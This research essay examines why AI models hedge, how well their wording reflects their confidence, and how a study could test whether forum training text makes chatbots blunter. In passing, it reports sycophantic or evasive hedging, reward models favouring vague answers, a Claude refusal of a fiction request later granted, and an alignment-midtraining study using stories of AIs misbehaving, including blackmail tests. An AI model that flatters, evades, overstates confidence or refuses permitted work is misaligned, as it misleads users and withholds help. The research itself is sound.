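People complain that assistants hedge too much, which seems odd if post-training discourages hedges. In a short LessWrong post, *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) says that models from OpenAI and Anthropic habitually add caveats and small disagreements. His example is a response from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 that called a claim wrong as stated but a weaker version plausible. Horn says he sees such language constantly and that it has little to do with whether the claim is true.

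The studies and the complaints may partly describe different models. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in assistants from 2023, while Horn was writing in November 2026. Developers could have trained assistants to qualify their answers in the meantime, and Horn wonders whether they did so to stop assistants from flattering users. The recent studies of reward models and calibration don't show whether hedging increased, because they did not count hedges in ordinary conversations.

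Both sides could also be right about the same model. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and adds a caveat to a random 40% of all its answers. It will qualify 32 correct answers, which annoys users who wanted a simple yes, and state 12 of its 20 wrong answers without any sign of doubt. The model hedges too much and warns too little because its caveats don't depend on whether an answer is right. According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), earlier research on hedging has not separated hesitancy a writer performs from real signs of doubt. Without that distinction, a count of hedges could support either complaint.

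Many of the complaints aren't about factual doubt. Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026) objects to Claude's preaching and cautious "honest notes". Claude refused to help with a short story in which aliens produce documents that cast doubt on religious claims, then agreed when given the same prompts in a new conversation. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026) describes complaints about therapeutic language, such as ChatGPT telling users to "take a breath" when they only wanted information.

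Anthropic has identified another kind of excessive hedging, in what Claude Mythos Preview says about its own experiences. *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes the company's report on the model, which has a section on this "excessive uncertainty." A model can hedge heavily about whether it has feelings but very little about factual questions, such as what the capital of Mauritania is.

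*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published description of how it wants its models to behave, criticises "wishy-washy" answers, needless disclaimers and "hedge-everything" help. But it also asks Claude to admit uncertainty and to avoid sounding more or less confident than it is. Following both instructions would mean using fewer disclaimers and expressing doubt more accurately, rather than becoming blunter or more hesitant overall.

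On contested political questions such as abortion, Anthropic wants Claude to discuss the arguments but keep its own opinion to itself by default. A user may call that hedging, but the model can still describe each side plainly. In its guidelines, Anthropic also forbids vagueness as a way of avoiding controversy and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Professional reticence and evasion are easier to distinguish in principle than in a reply, so some of what users dislike may come from a model that distinguishes them poorly.

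OpenAI's guidelines for its models similarly list "Express uncertainty" and "Assume an objective point of view" as separate rules, according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Another rule covers giving information without regulated advice, the kind of situation that produces disclaimers about doctors and lawyers. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

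These documents are evidence of what developers want, but their models may behave differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's released models do not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude. A more direct check would count hedges and disclaimers separately in a model's answers on settled and disputed topics. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes similar tests, including one that looks for disputed claims stated without any hedge.

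Anthropic also suggests that training on disclaimers might affect more than the intended behavior. If Claude were taught to always recommend professional help when a conversation turned to emotions, it might infer that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. This kind of speaker inference could also make a model hedge more on unrelated subjects.

### Vague answers without hedges

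Reward models may also encourage evasion without hedging. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them vaguer, then compared the preferences of people and models. Their example of a vague answer about exercise says that it helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. The more specific version explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. Neither version contains hedges, but the vague one makes much weaker claims.

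Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on 100 pairs of answers, mostly to questions about language technology, and had three people judge each pair. The reward models chose the vague answer far more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority of the judges on more than half of the pairs. The researchers suggest that vague claims are harder to prove false, so they may have been penalised less in the training data. They reduced such biases by adding training examples in which the worse answer was the vaguer one, but the average rate of disagreement across all five biases they studied fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

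Together with the results of Fein and colleagues, this suggests that some reward models give lower scores to "I'm not sure" and higher scores to vague answers. An assistant trained on such scores would rarely express doubt about facts but would still seem evasive to users. That would explain much of the conflict between the studies and the complaints. No one has yet tested this by training an assistant with and without both biases.

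### Whether early text survives later training

Developers can change an assistant's tone quickly. On February 10, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to give it a more measured tone (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026). Three weeks later it announced GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said would "reduce the cringe". OpenAI did not explain how it made either change, but new post-training or new instructions are more likely causes than a new collection of web text. The updates don't show whether the original training text has a lasting effect.

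The best evidence on that question concerns good and bad behaviour in AI systems. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compares three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on about 230,000 synthetic documents in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well, and another on documents in which it behaves badly. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. The third copy skipped this stage, called midtraining because it falls between pretraining and post-training.

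All three copies then went through the same post-training: fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.

The documents came from the *Alignment Pretraining* project. On questions that resembled them, the copy trained on good examples chose the better action most often and the copy trained on bad examples chose it least often, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original project, where the two kinds of model scored about 75% and 60%. They were smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook, which resembled the documents slightly less.

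On more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents usually produced similar scores. In one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the copy trained on good ones, and both did at least as well as the copy that had skipped midtraining. On agentic tasks, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable. Further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did, and it improved them on every conversational test except the one about blackmail.

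This result could easily apply to tone. The experiment rewarded right answers, and those rewards still outweighed the documents in most settings. Chatbot developers often also reward the manner of an answer, so they should have an even better chance of overriding a tone that came from forum posts.

But tone could also be more persistent than the effect of the documents. The documents were stories and articles about what an AI chose to do, and a model could learn from them without changing how it writes. Forum posts carry their tone in every sentence. The effect of the documents also lasted in situations that resembled them, and situations that resemble forum text might be common. A casual message looks more like a forum thread than a coding task does, so an assistant might be blunt in casual conversation and sound ordinary on coding tasks.

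The amount and timing of the text also matter. In the OLMo experiment, the models with the most 4chan text were pretrained on roughly 5.6 billion tokens of it, about 16 times the 340 million tokens OpenAI used. OpenAI acknowledges that its amount may have been too small and that adding documents earlier might have had a more lasting effect. Llama's partial recovery after training on X posts shows that later training doesn't always undo the effects of earlier text.

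Toxic text early in training might unexpectedly make a model better behaved later. In the OLMo experiment, the model trained with 10% 4chan text ended up less toxic after preference training than the model trained on clean text. OpenAI's researchers mention this as a possible parallel to a puzzling result of their own. They suggest that documents about misbehaviour of any kind may have made it easier for the model to learn good behaviour later.

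*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) provides a little evidence about how post-training affects one habit of style, the use of em dashes. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,200 words of essays, and the post-trained version used none in about 9,200. This difference could be due to chance, since all four would fall in the base model's essays about one time in twenty if both versions used dashes equally often. The base version also produced 28 features of Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, compared with 5 in the post-trained version. Post-training apparently suppressed a habit from pretraining in this model, but the paper concludes that a different procedure could strengthen it.

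## How assertive tone relates to honesty and calibration

A language model's answer is honest when the model's information supports it and it conveys the model's actual level of confidence. Both blunt and hesitant answers can fail to do this, although people often call blunt chatbots honest and hesitant ones evasive. A developer who removes hedges from a model's answers may be removing evasion or hiding uncertainty.

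### What a model knows and how sure it sounds

Four things can vary separately: whether a model has learned the right answer, how strongly it internally favours its answer over the alternatives, how certain its wording sounds, and whether its statements match the information it has.

A model that has thoroughly learned a popular misconception may have high confidence in it. If it states the misconception flatly, it is wrong and overconfident, but it isn't misrepresenting its information. If a model states a lucky guess just as flatly, it is right but has overstated its confidence.

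Suppose a programmer asks whether a function will work on an empty list.

| The model's information | Its reply | Manner |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence that the function crashes | "No, it crashes on an empty list." | Blunt and honest |
| Weak evidence that it works | "Yes, it handles empty lists." | Blunt and dishonest |
| Weak evidence that it works | "I think so, but I'm not sure, so test it first." | Hedged and honest |
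| Strong evidence that it crashes | "It may be worth thinking about edge cases." | Hedged and evasive |

"Dishonest" here means only that the reply overstates the evidence, which a model can do without intending to deceive. The programmer sees the answers but not the evidence behind them, so the two blunt answers look equally trustworthy.

To tell such answers apart, researchers need an estimate of the model's internal confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes one method, which is to ask the same question many times and check whether the answers contradict one another. A model that gives the same birth year every time has high internal confidence, even if it sometimes adds "I think". A second model then rates how decisive the wording sounds. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), such ratings correlated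 at 0.88 with people's ratings of short answers.

Comparing the two estimates gives a score for how well a model's wording matches its confidence. A score of 0.5 means the two are unrelated, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. So a current model's tone is a poor guide to its confidence, let alone to whether it is right.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied unprompted hedging. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with a key detail missing. For instance, one question asked about Geronimo's tribe in the complete version and the tribe of "this chief" in the other. When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and their error rate rose from 39% to 52%.

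The models' wording gave little sign that they were guessing. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions.

The hedges carried some information. Across both versions, 64% of answers with a hedge were wrong, compared with 40% of answers without one. But three-quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge. Sadi and colleagues summarise this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 would mean the wording was useless for telling wrong answers from right ones.

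The prompt asked for concise answers, so the models might have hedged more under other instructions. The hedging rates also depend on what counts as a hedge. The two raters agreed only moderately at first, but agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions.

### Using one tone for every answer

In the earlier example of 20 answers, the model was right nine times out of ten when it said "I'm sure" and four times out of ten when it said "maybe". Suppose a developer trains it either to state everything plainly, which readers take to mean 90% confidence, or to hedge everything, which readers take to mean 50%.

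| Wording | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" for ten answers, "maybe" for ten | 65% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Plain statements throughout | 65% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Hedges throughout | 65% | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Both changes make the scores worse. If a model expresses the same confidence $c$ in every answer and a share $a$ of its answers is right, then

$$\text{BS} = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

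The first term is the error from sounding too sure or not sure enough on average. The second, about 0.23 here, remains no matter which tone the developer picks, because a single tone can't show users which answers to doubt. Users lose that information if the developer removes every hedge or adds hedges everywhere.

Hedging every answer gives a lower expected calibration error (ECE) here than stating every answer plainly, but only because the model is often wrong. The two would have the same ECE at 70% accuracy, and above that plain statements would have the lower ECE. At 90% accuracy, plain statements would have an ECE of 0 and constant hedging an ECE of 0.4. Dropping hedges therefore harms calibration less, on average, as models become more accurate, although the remaining errors would still be worded as confidently as the correct answers.

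### How people respond to hedges and plain statements

The example assumes that people treat a plain statement as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues tested this by showing 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of an AI's answer. Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They chose to look up answers with hedges about 90% of the time. They relied on both plain statements and answers with boosters nearly 90% of the time, so a model that never mentions its confidence still sounds confident.

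Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds of a game in which they saw full answers and learned whether each decision had been correct. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When boosters always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, people made the correct decision 97% of the time.

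For the second group, the AI gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds. People relied on such answers 73% of the time. The AI's wording was perfectly informative in the last 30 rounds, but people made the correct decision in only 86% of them. For the third group, the AI instead hedged five right answers early on, and people recovered completely, reaching 98% correct decisions.

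Early overconfidence therefore did more lasting damage than early underconfidence. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people never fully corrected their view of the overconfident AI. The overall score doesn't show whether people still trusted it too much or had become too suspicious of boosters that were now reliable. The groups were also small.

Under the same scoring rule, a user who relies on the "I'm sure" answers and looks up the "maybe" ones would score 8 points on the 20 answers. If every answer were a plain statement, the user would rely on all of them and score 6. If every answer were hedged, the user would look them all up and score 0. Plain statements score higher than hedges here, the reverse of their order in the calibration scores, because a wrong answer loses only one point. If it lost three, the totals would be 6, −8 and 0, so blunt answers suit film trivia, where errors do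 little harm, much better than drug doses.

People also read the same kind of marker differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had bilingual people make similar choices in English and in French, German or Japanese. Participants relied on answers with boosters 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They were also more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, where hedges are routine. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but this didn't protect users, because they paid less attention to the hedges. A model that hedges constantly in English could well have the same problem.

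*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that separated a hesitant tone from useful hedging. It used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI chooses and places one. Participants read the AI's message, usually without seeing its board, and decided whether to accept the move. The table gives the results for four versions of the message.

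| The AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 85.5 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 85.7 |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 58.5 |
| With the description, and hedges where the model reported more uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 56.6 |

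The two hedged versions sounded almost equally unsure but affected people very differently. When researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges, people rejected many more wrong moves and only a few more right ones. When they used the model's own reported uncertainty, people became more suspicious of all the moves. On the moves in this study, that reported uncertainty identified mistakes no better than chance, so that version was close to a test of random hedging.

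The second version contained no hedges, and the AI sounded as confident as before. People still caught more mistakes, because a precise description let them notice that the AI had picked the wrong piece. Specific claims can therefore help users even when the model shows no doubt. However, the participants were judging recordings and might behave differently when solving a puzzle themselves.

Extra information about uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, but found no sign that it helped them detect errors. Marking the uncertainty of the whole answer left people less confident in their own final answers.

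In ordinary use, people often can't learn how far to trust a model's confidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues did not vary hedging, but their result suggests that Zhou's participants learned to use the markers partly because they got repeated feedback during the game on who was right.

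Access to a model may change how people express their own doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) asked people questions about films that were chosen to be hard for them and likely to make the model invent an answer. People who could consult the model were less willing to say they didn't know, even when its advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

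### Tact that looks like doubt

Some hedges don't reflect how sure a model is. In the study where they told models about a user's mood, Li and colleagues also compared how models worded their replies to people's opinions. Models hedged more when they disagreed or partly disagreed with the user than when they agreed. They also used fewer boosters (words that express certainty) when they disagreed.

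Part of this difference could be real doubt, since the opinions that models dispute may be harder to judge. But models also hedged more when they were told about the user's mood, even though the post stayed the same. A user's loneliness isn't evidence about whether an opinion is correct, so some of the hedging must be social.

In one example, a man on jury duty recognised the defendant, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. When a model was asked to evaluate him as the narrator of the story, it called his actions highly unethical and potentially illegal. When he was presented as the user, it told him that it "might have been beneficial" to disclose the connection. The word "might" suggests doubt that the first answer did not contain.

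Tactful wording isn't necessarily dishonest. A model that says "I think this argument has a problem" still tells the user about the problem, and most people understand that "I think" can be a form of politeness. But a reader can't easily tell a polite "I think" from a doubtful one. If models hedge when they disagree and are emphatic when they agree, a user who takes the wording literally will conclude that the models are surest when they say the user is right.

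Other social cues may also lead a model to add or remove hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that a user's own uncertainty influences how uncertain a model sounds, and suggests that models may also play down doubt to seem more helpful.

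### Does less hedging make a model more honest?

Bluntness is easiest to justify when a model has already reached a judgment. Li and colleagues found that models withheld more than a quarter of their criticisms when the person concerned was the user, and a blunter model might have stated them. Evasive answers are also hard to prove wrong, and a benchmark can reward them, as TruthfulQA does by counting "No comment" as truthful. A definite claim gives the user something to check, as the precise descriptions did in the puzzle experiment. If a model adds some caveats regardless of how sure it is, deleting those loses no information and makes the remaining ones easier to notice.

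The case against bluntness is strongest for questions of fact. People hear a plain statement as a confident one, they often cannot find out that it was wrong, and models already state most of their wrong answers without a hedge. Removing the remaining hedges would take away one of the few warnings users get.

The results of Sadi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much those hedges help users. Suppose users score a point for relying on a right answer, lose one for relying on a wrong answer and score nothing for looking the answer up instead. At the error rates in that study, users would score about 11 points per 100 answers if they relied on every answer, and about 16 if they looked up the hedged ones. Even hedges that miss most errors would therefore be worth keeping, unless users also value the time they spend looking things up.

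The two cases mostly concern different hedges, and each seems right about its own. A developer should want a model to drop "might" when it only softens a firm judgment and keep it when it marks an uncertain claim. Counting or deleting words can't distinguish these uses. Training on blunt forum text is unlikely to teach the difference either, because a poster's wording depends on the poster's knowledge and manners, and a model that copies it may be more or less reliable on the subject than the poster was.

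### Training a model to express its confidence

A more direct approach is to train a model on the match between its stated confidence and its accuracy, which post-training often makes worse. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, asked models to answer a question and then give a confidence from 0 to 100. Their training method looks at the probability $q_i$ that the model assigns to each possible number $i$ and minimises

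$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score for one answer, averaged over the numbers the model might state. The model can't do well by always choosing a low number, because that is costly when it is right. If its chance of being right is $\eta$ and it states a confidence $p$, the average cost is

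$$\eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2 = (p-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta),$$

which is lowest when $p = \eta$. The model does best by reporting its real chance of being right.

The training needed only 2,000 questions, all from HotpotQA. Across five sets of questions, it reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.277 to 0.108. Qwen2.5 7B improved less, from 0.378 to 0.287.

The team also tested whether the numerical training improved calibration in words. They told the Llama model to express its uncertainty in its answer and had GPT-4o convert phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" into percentages. Average ECE fell from 0.191 to 0.148, although it rose on one of the five sets. The gain was much smaller than for numbers, partly because the untrained model's words were already better calibrated than its numbers. Because they explicitly told the model to express uncertainty, the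 test doesn't show whether it would hedge more accurately in an ordinary conversation.

Developers can also train how a model hedges. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Eikema and colleagues (2025) found that models use hedging words inconsistently, and proposed a fine-tuning method that made those words better calibrated.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) reported a larger improvement in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

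However, the two figures were measured in different ways. Before training, the models stated their confidence in words or digits. Afterwards, a simple classifier read it from their internal activity. Some of the rise could therefore come from the new method, and the study can't determine how much, because an untrained classifier would have given arbitrary results. The training also left the modified networks unable to answer questions, so they could only supply a confidence score for the original models. The result shows that researchers can extract a useful signal, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has learned to express it.

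Yax and colleagues also found a limit to what the models had learned. On arithmetic similar to the training questions, one model's predicted accuracy correlated with its real accuracy at 0.99. On new medical topics, that correlation was 0.81, and the predictions correlated more closely with the model's consistency (0.94). Consistency is how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong, over the others.

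As a result, the model greatly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it consistently chose the same wrong answer. Training of this kind may help a model admit when it is guessing, but on unfamiliar subjects it would do little about firmly held misconceptions. In those cases, a model could report its internal confidence faithfully and still mislead users.

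## What a study would need to show

To test whether forum text makes a chatbot hedge less, researchers have to change only its training text and count the hedges in its answers. None of the main cases does both.

| Case | Text | Training stage | Compared with | Measured | Hedges counted in the model's output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2023 | Stack Exchange posts | None | Questions against answers | Hedges and boosters in the posts | No |
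| Chen and colleagues | Classical Chinese, web pages or Japanese Wikipedia | Pretraining | Models in other languages | Expressions of doubt | Yes |
| GPT-4chan | 4chan posts | Fine-tuning | GPT-J and GPT-3 | Truthfulness | No |
| *Assistant_Pepe_70B* | 4chan posts, with a deliberate negativity bias | Fine-tuning | Llama assistants | Knowledge and willingness to share it | No |
| Li and colleagues | 4chan posts added to filtered web pages | Pretraining | The same model without 4chan posts | Toxicity and general ability | No |
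| Xing and colleagues | Short, popular posts from X | Continued pretraining, then instruction tuning | Long, unpopular posts from X | Reasoning, long texts, safety and personality | No |
| Cima and colleagues | Reddit replies | Fine-tuning | Curated arguments alone | Moderator-style framing, toxicity and length | No |
| *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* | Factual answers with added swearing | Fine-tuning | The polite originals | Misalignment and coherence | No |
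| Grok | Posts from X and much else | Training and fine-tuning | Earlier versions and rival models | Calibration and honesty | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | No deliberate difference | Post-training | Base and post-trained versions | Hedges and boosters | Yes |

For the popular claim to be true, forum text has to change how much a base model hedges, and the change has to persist after post-training. Nobody has measured the first effect. Chen and colleagues came closest, but their models differed in language as well as in training text.

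*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides indirect evidence that traits can survive post-training. It describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. These directions appeared very early in pretraining, and those found in a base model could still steer its post-trained versions. The paper suggests that the next step is to find out which aspects of the training data produce them.

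The cases also don't separate a text's source from its wording. A 4chan post differs from an encyclopedia entry in topic, length, rudeness and accuracy as well as hedging. If a model trained on 4chan hedged less, its developer wouldn't know whether to filter out the whole site or only its unhedged claims.

### Three factors

A factorial experiment varies several factors in every combination, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each. This one needs three factors: the source of the text (forum or edited), its assertiveness (the same content with or without hedges) and post-training (none or standard). The first two give four training texts. A single claim might appear in them like this:

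| Source | With hedges | Without hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "i think its the capacitor, maybe swap it" | "its the capacitor, swap it" |
| Edited | "The fault probably lies in the capacitor, which may need replacing." | "The fault lies in the capacitor, which needs replacing." |

Researchers would pretrain a base model on each text, mixed into the same large collection of ordinary web pages. They would then give a copy of each model the same post-training and test all eight versions.

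Comparing hedged with unhedged text from the same source isolates the effect of the hedges. Comparing forum with edited text that hedges equally often isolates everything else about forums, such as slang and the kind of person who posts there. To see how much of the first effect survives post-training, let $h$ be the share of answers that contain a hedge. The average effect of hedged text is

$$D_p = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(h_{F,H,p} - h_{F,U,p}) + (h_{E,H,p} - h_{E,U,p})\bigr],$$

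where $F$ and $E$ stand for forum and edited text, $H$ and $U$ for hedged and unhedged, and $p$ for whether the model has had post-training. If $D$ is 6 percentage points in the base models and 2 points in the assistants, a third of the effect has survived.

The popular claim is about forum text as people write it, so the study should also include forum text and edited text in their original form. Comparing the two would show whether the claim is true, and the four rewritten texts would help explain why.

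### Finding comparable text

Tools for sorting web pages make such a study much easier than it would have been a few years ago. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a collection of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats. Comment sections, a format that includes discussion forums and sites like Reddit, made up 8.3% of the collection, and question-and-answer forums made up another 0.8%, for a total of about 18 billion tokens. News articles (9.0%) and knowledge articles such as Wikipedia's (3.6%) could supply the edited text.

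Topic and format were nearly independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means unrelated, so researchers should be able to find forum and edited pages on most of the same subjects. The small classifier that sorted the pages matched a much larger model's choice of format 91.8% of the time, but only 80.5% for the hardest format. Both figures exclude pages on which the larger model was unsure, so researchers should check a sample by hand.

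Wettig and colleagues found that two popular quality filters have opposite effects on forum text. FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages, cut the share of comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4%. DCLM-fasttext, which selects text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, raised it to 12.4%. Filtered training data may therefore contain more forum posts than unfiltered data, which is a good reason to vary the amount of forum text directly instead of comparing a "filtered" model with an "unfiltered" one.

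The texts need to match in five other respects:

- **Topic.** People hedge more about some subjects than others.
- **Length.** A model that learns from short posts may write short answers, which have less room for hedges.
- **Toxicity.** Abusive posts could make a model rude, and readers may mistake rudeness for certainty.
- **Factual accuracy.** False claims could make a model wrong more often, which would worsen its calibration even if its wording stayed the same.
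- **Token count.** Extra training can change a model whatever the text, and the OLMo models with more 4chan text also had more training.

Deleting hedges makes a text shorter. Removing "I think" and "maybe" from a 150-word answer shortens it by 2%. Researchers can make up the difference with ordinary web pages, which keeps the total amount of training text equal without adding forum posts.

DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, has already varied the share of conversational text in this way. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), the paper that introduced its BeyondWeb dataset, describes the experiment. The team used the sorting tool to raise the share from its natural 3.67% to 10%, 20% and 50%, and trained a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens each time. Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks rose from 43.2% to 43.5%, 44.0% and 44.1%,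 levelling off beyond a 20% share.

BeyondWeb measured accuracy, not tone. Its conversational text consisted of transcripts, customer support pages, FAQs and question-and-answer forums. It left out comment sections, which contain most of what people mean by forum text.

### Adding and removing hedges

A study should remove hedges without adding boosters, because an experiment that replaced "I think" with "definitely" could not show which change had affected the model. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that the two had different effects when language models reviewed academic papers rewritten to sound more or less confident. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three reviewing models. Removing boosters from those versions made a significant difference for only one model, and adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered scores.

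A language model would have to do most of the rewriting, and language models often change how certain a text sounds without being asked. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines this problem, including whether it depends on how likely the model rates a claim to be true. If it does, the model might remove hedges from claims it rates as likely and leave them on claims it rates as less likely. The "unhedged" text would then keep hedges where they were most useful, and a model trained on it might look better calibrated than it should.

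Researchers can reduce this risk by rewriting only the sentences that need it and checking a sample of true and false claims separately. They could also add hedges by rule. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes attaching a fixed phrase to the end of a claim or having a model work the hedge into the sentence. The fixed phrase leaves the claim unchanged, but millions of identical endings would sound unlike anything people write. For the second, more natural method, the prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* is a useful starting point because it gives the model a list of suitable hedges and tells it to change only the tone.

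### What to measure

The main outcome should be the share of answers that contain at least one hedge, and researchers should commit to it before seeing any results. If they tested a dozen independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one would appear to change by luck alone. A truthfulness benchmark is a poor substitute for counting hedges. Even Kilcher admitted that GPT-4chan's score might reflect the test's shortcomings, according to Fortune (2022).

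*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides short lists of hedges (such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear") and boosters (such as "clearly" and "definitely") that a study could count. The method ignores a word if a negation such as "not" appears just before it, so "not clearly" isn't counted as a booster. But "not clearly" expresses doubt, so a study of hedging should count it. The lists would also need additions for forum text, starting with "I think", "I guess" and "100%".

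A study should count boosters and disclaimers separately. Factual questions will get few disclaimers, so it should include some medical and legal questions too. It should also use both casual and formal wording. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that a person may write formally at work and casually with friends while keeping the same values, and a model's tone may vary in the same way.

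Human raters should judge a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and score certainty and rudeness separately. Cima and colleagues instead showed people the 20 most typical replies from each version of their model, which left out all the replies that were toxic by their threshold. Their automated scores couldn't replace human ratings either, since the two gave somewhat opposite rankings of the versions.

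Accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score would show whether a change in wording made the answers more or less informative. Small models answer hard questions little better than chance, so most questions should be easy. Researchers also need to decide in advance how much confidence a statement without hedging expresses.

Finally, the test should include questions with no known answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* used SelfAware, a collection that contains many of them. Questions about things nobody recorded, such as what a particular sailor ate on a particular day, are safer than unsolved problems, which someone may solve. The study should measure how much more often a model hedges or declines on unanswerable questions than on ordinary ones. If unhedged training text reduces hedging on ordinary questions but not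 on unanswerable ones, the model has become blunter without becoming less honest about what it doesn't know.

### What each explanation predicts

Erosion needs an extra test because it affects an assistant that has already learned a careful manner. Researchers could take one finished assistant and continue its pretraining on each of the four rewritten texts.

| Explanation | Base models | After standard post-training | Finished assistant with further training |
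|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Unhedged text from either source reduces hedging, mainly in similar settings | The same pattern, probably weaker | The same pattern as in the base models |
| Speaker inference | Forum and edited text have different effects even when they hedge equally often, and the change spreads to new topics | The difference remains if the assistant takes on traits of the forum posters | The change spreads to new topics |
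| Erosion | No difference between texts | No difference between texts | All four texts change hedging by about the same amount |

Assertive training text could also affect a model through speaker inference, since people who never hedge may seem confident in general. To distinguish this from copying, researchers could keep a few rarer hedges, such as "as far as I can tell", equally common in the hedged and unhedged texts. If models are copying, they should keep using those phrases at the same rate. If they are inferring a speaker, models trained on the otherwise unhedged text should use them less, because a confident person would.

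If the popular claim is right, the assistant trained on unaltered forum text should hedge less after post-training than the one trained on unaltered edited text.

### How many answers

Suppose that 12% of one model's answers contain a hedge and that researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 9% in another. They use the usual 5% significance level and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of answers they need from each model is

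$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1875}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}630.$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.12 and $p_2$ is 0.09. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. The answers should be to 1,630 different questions, because repeated answers to one question tend to resemble each other.

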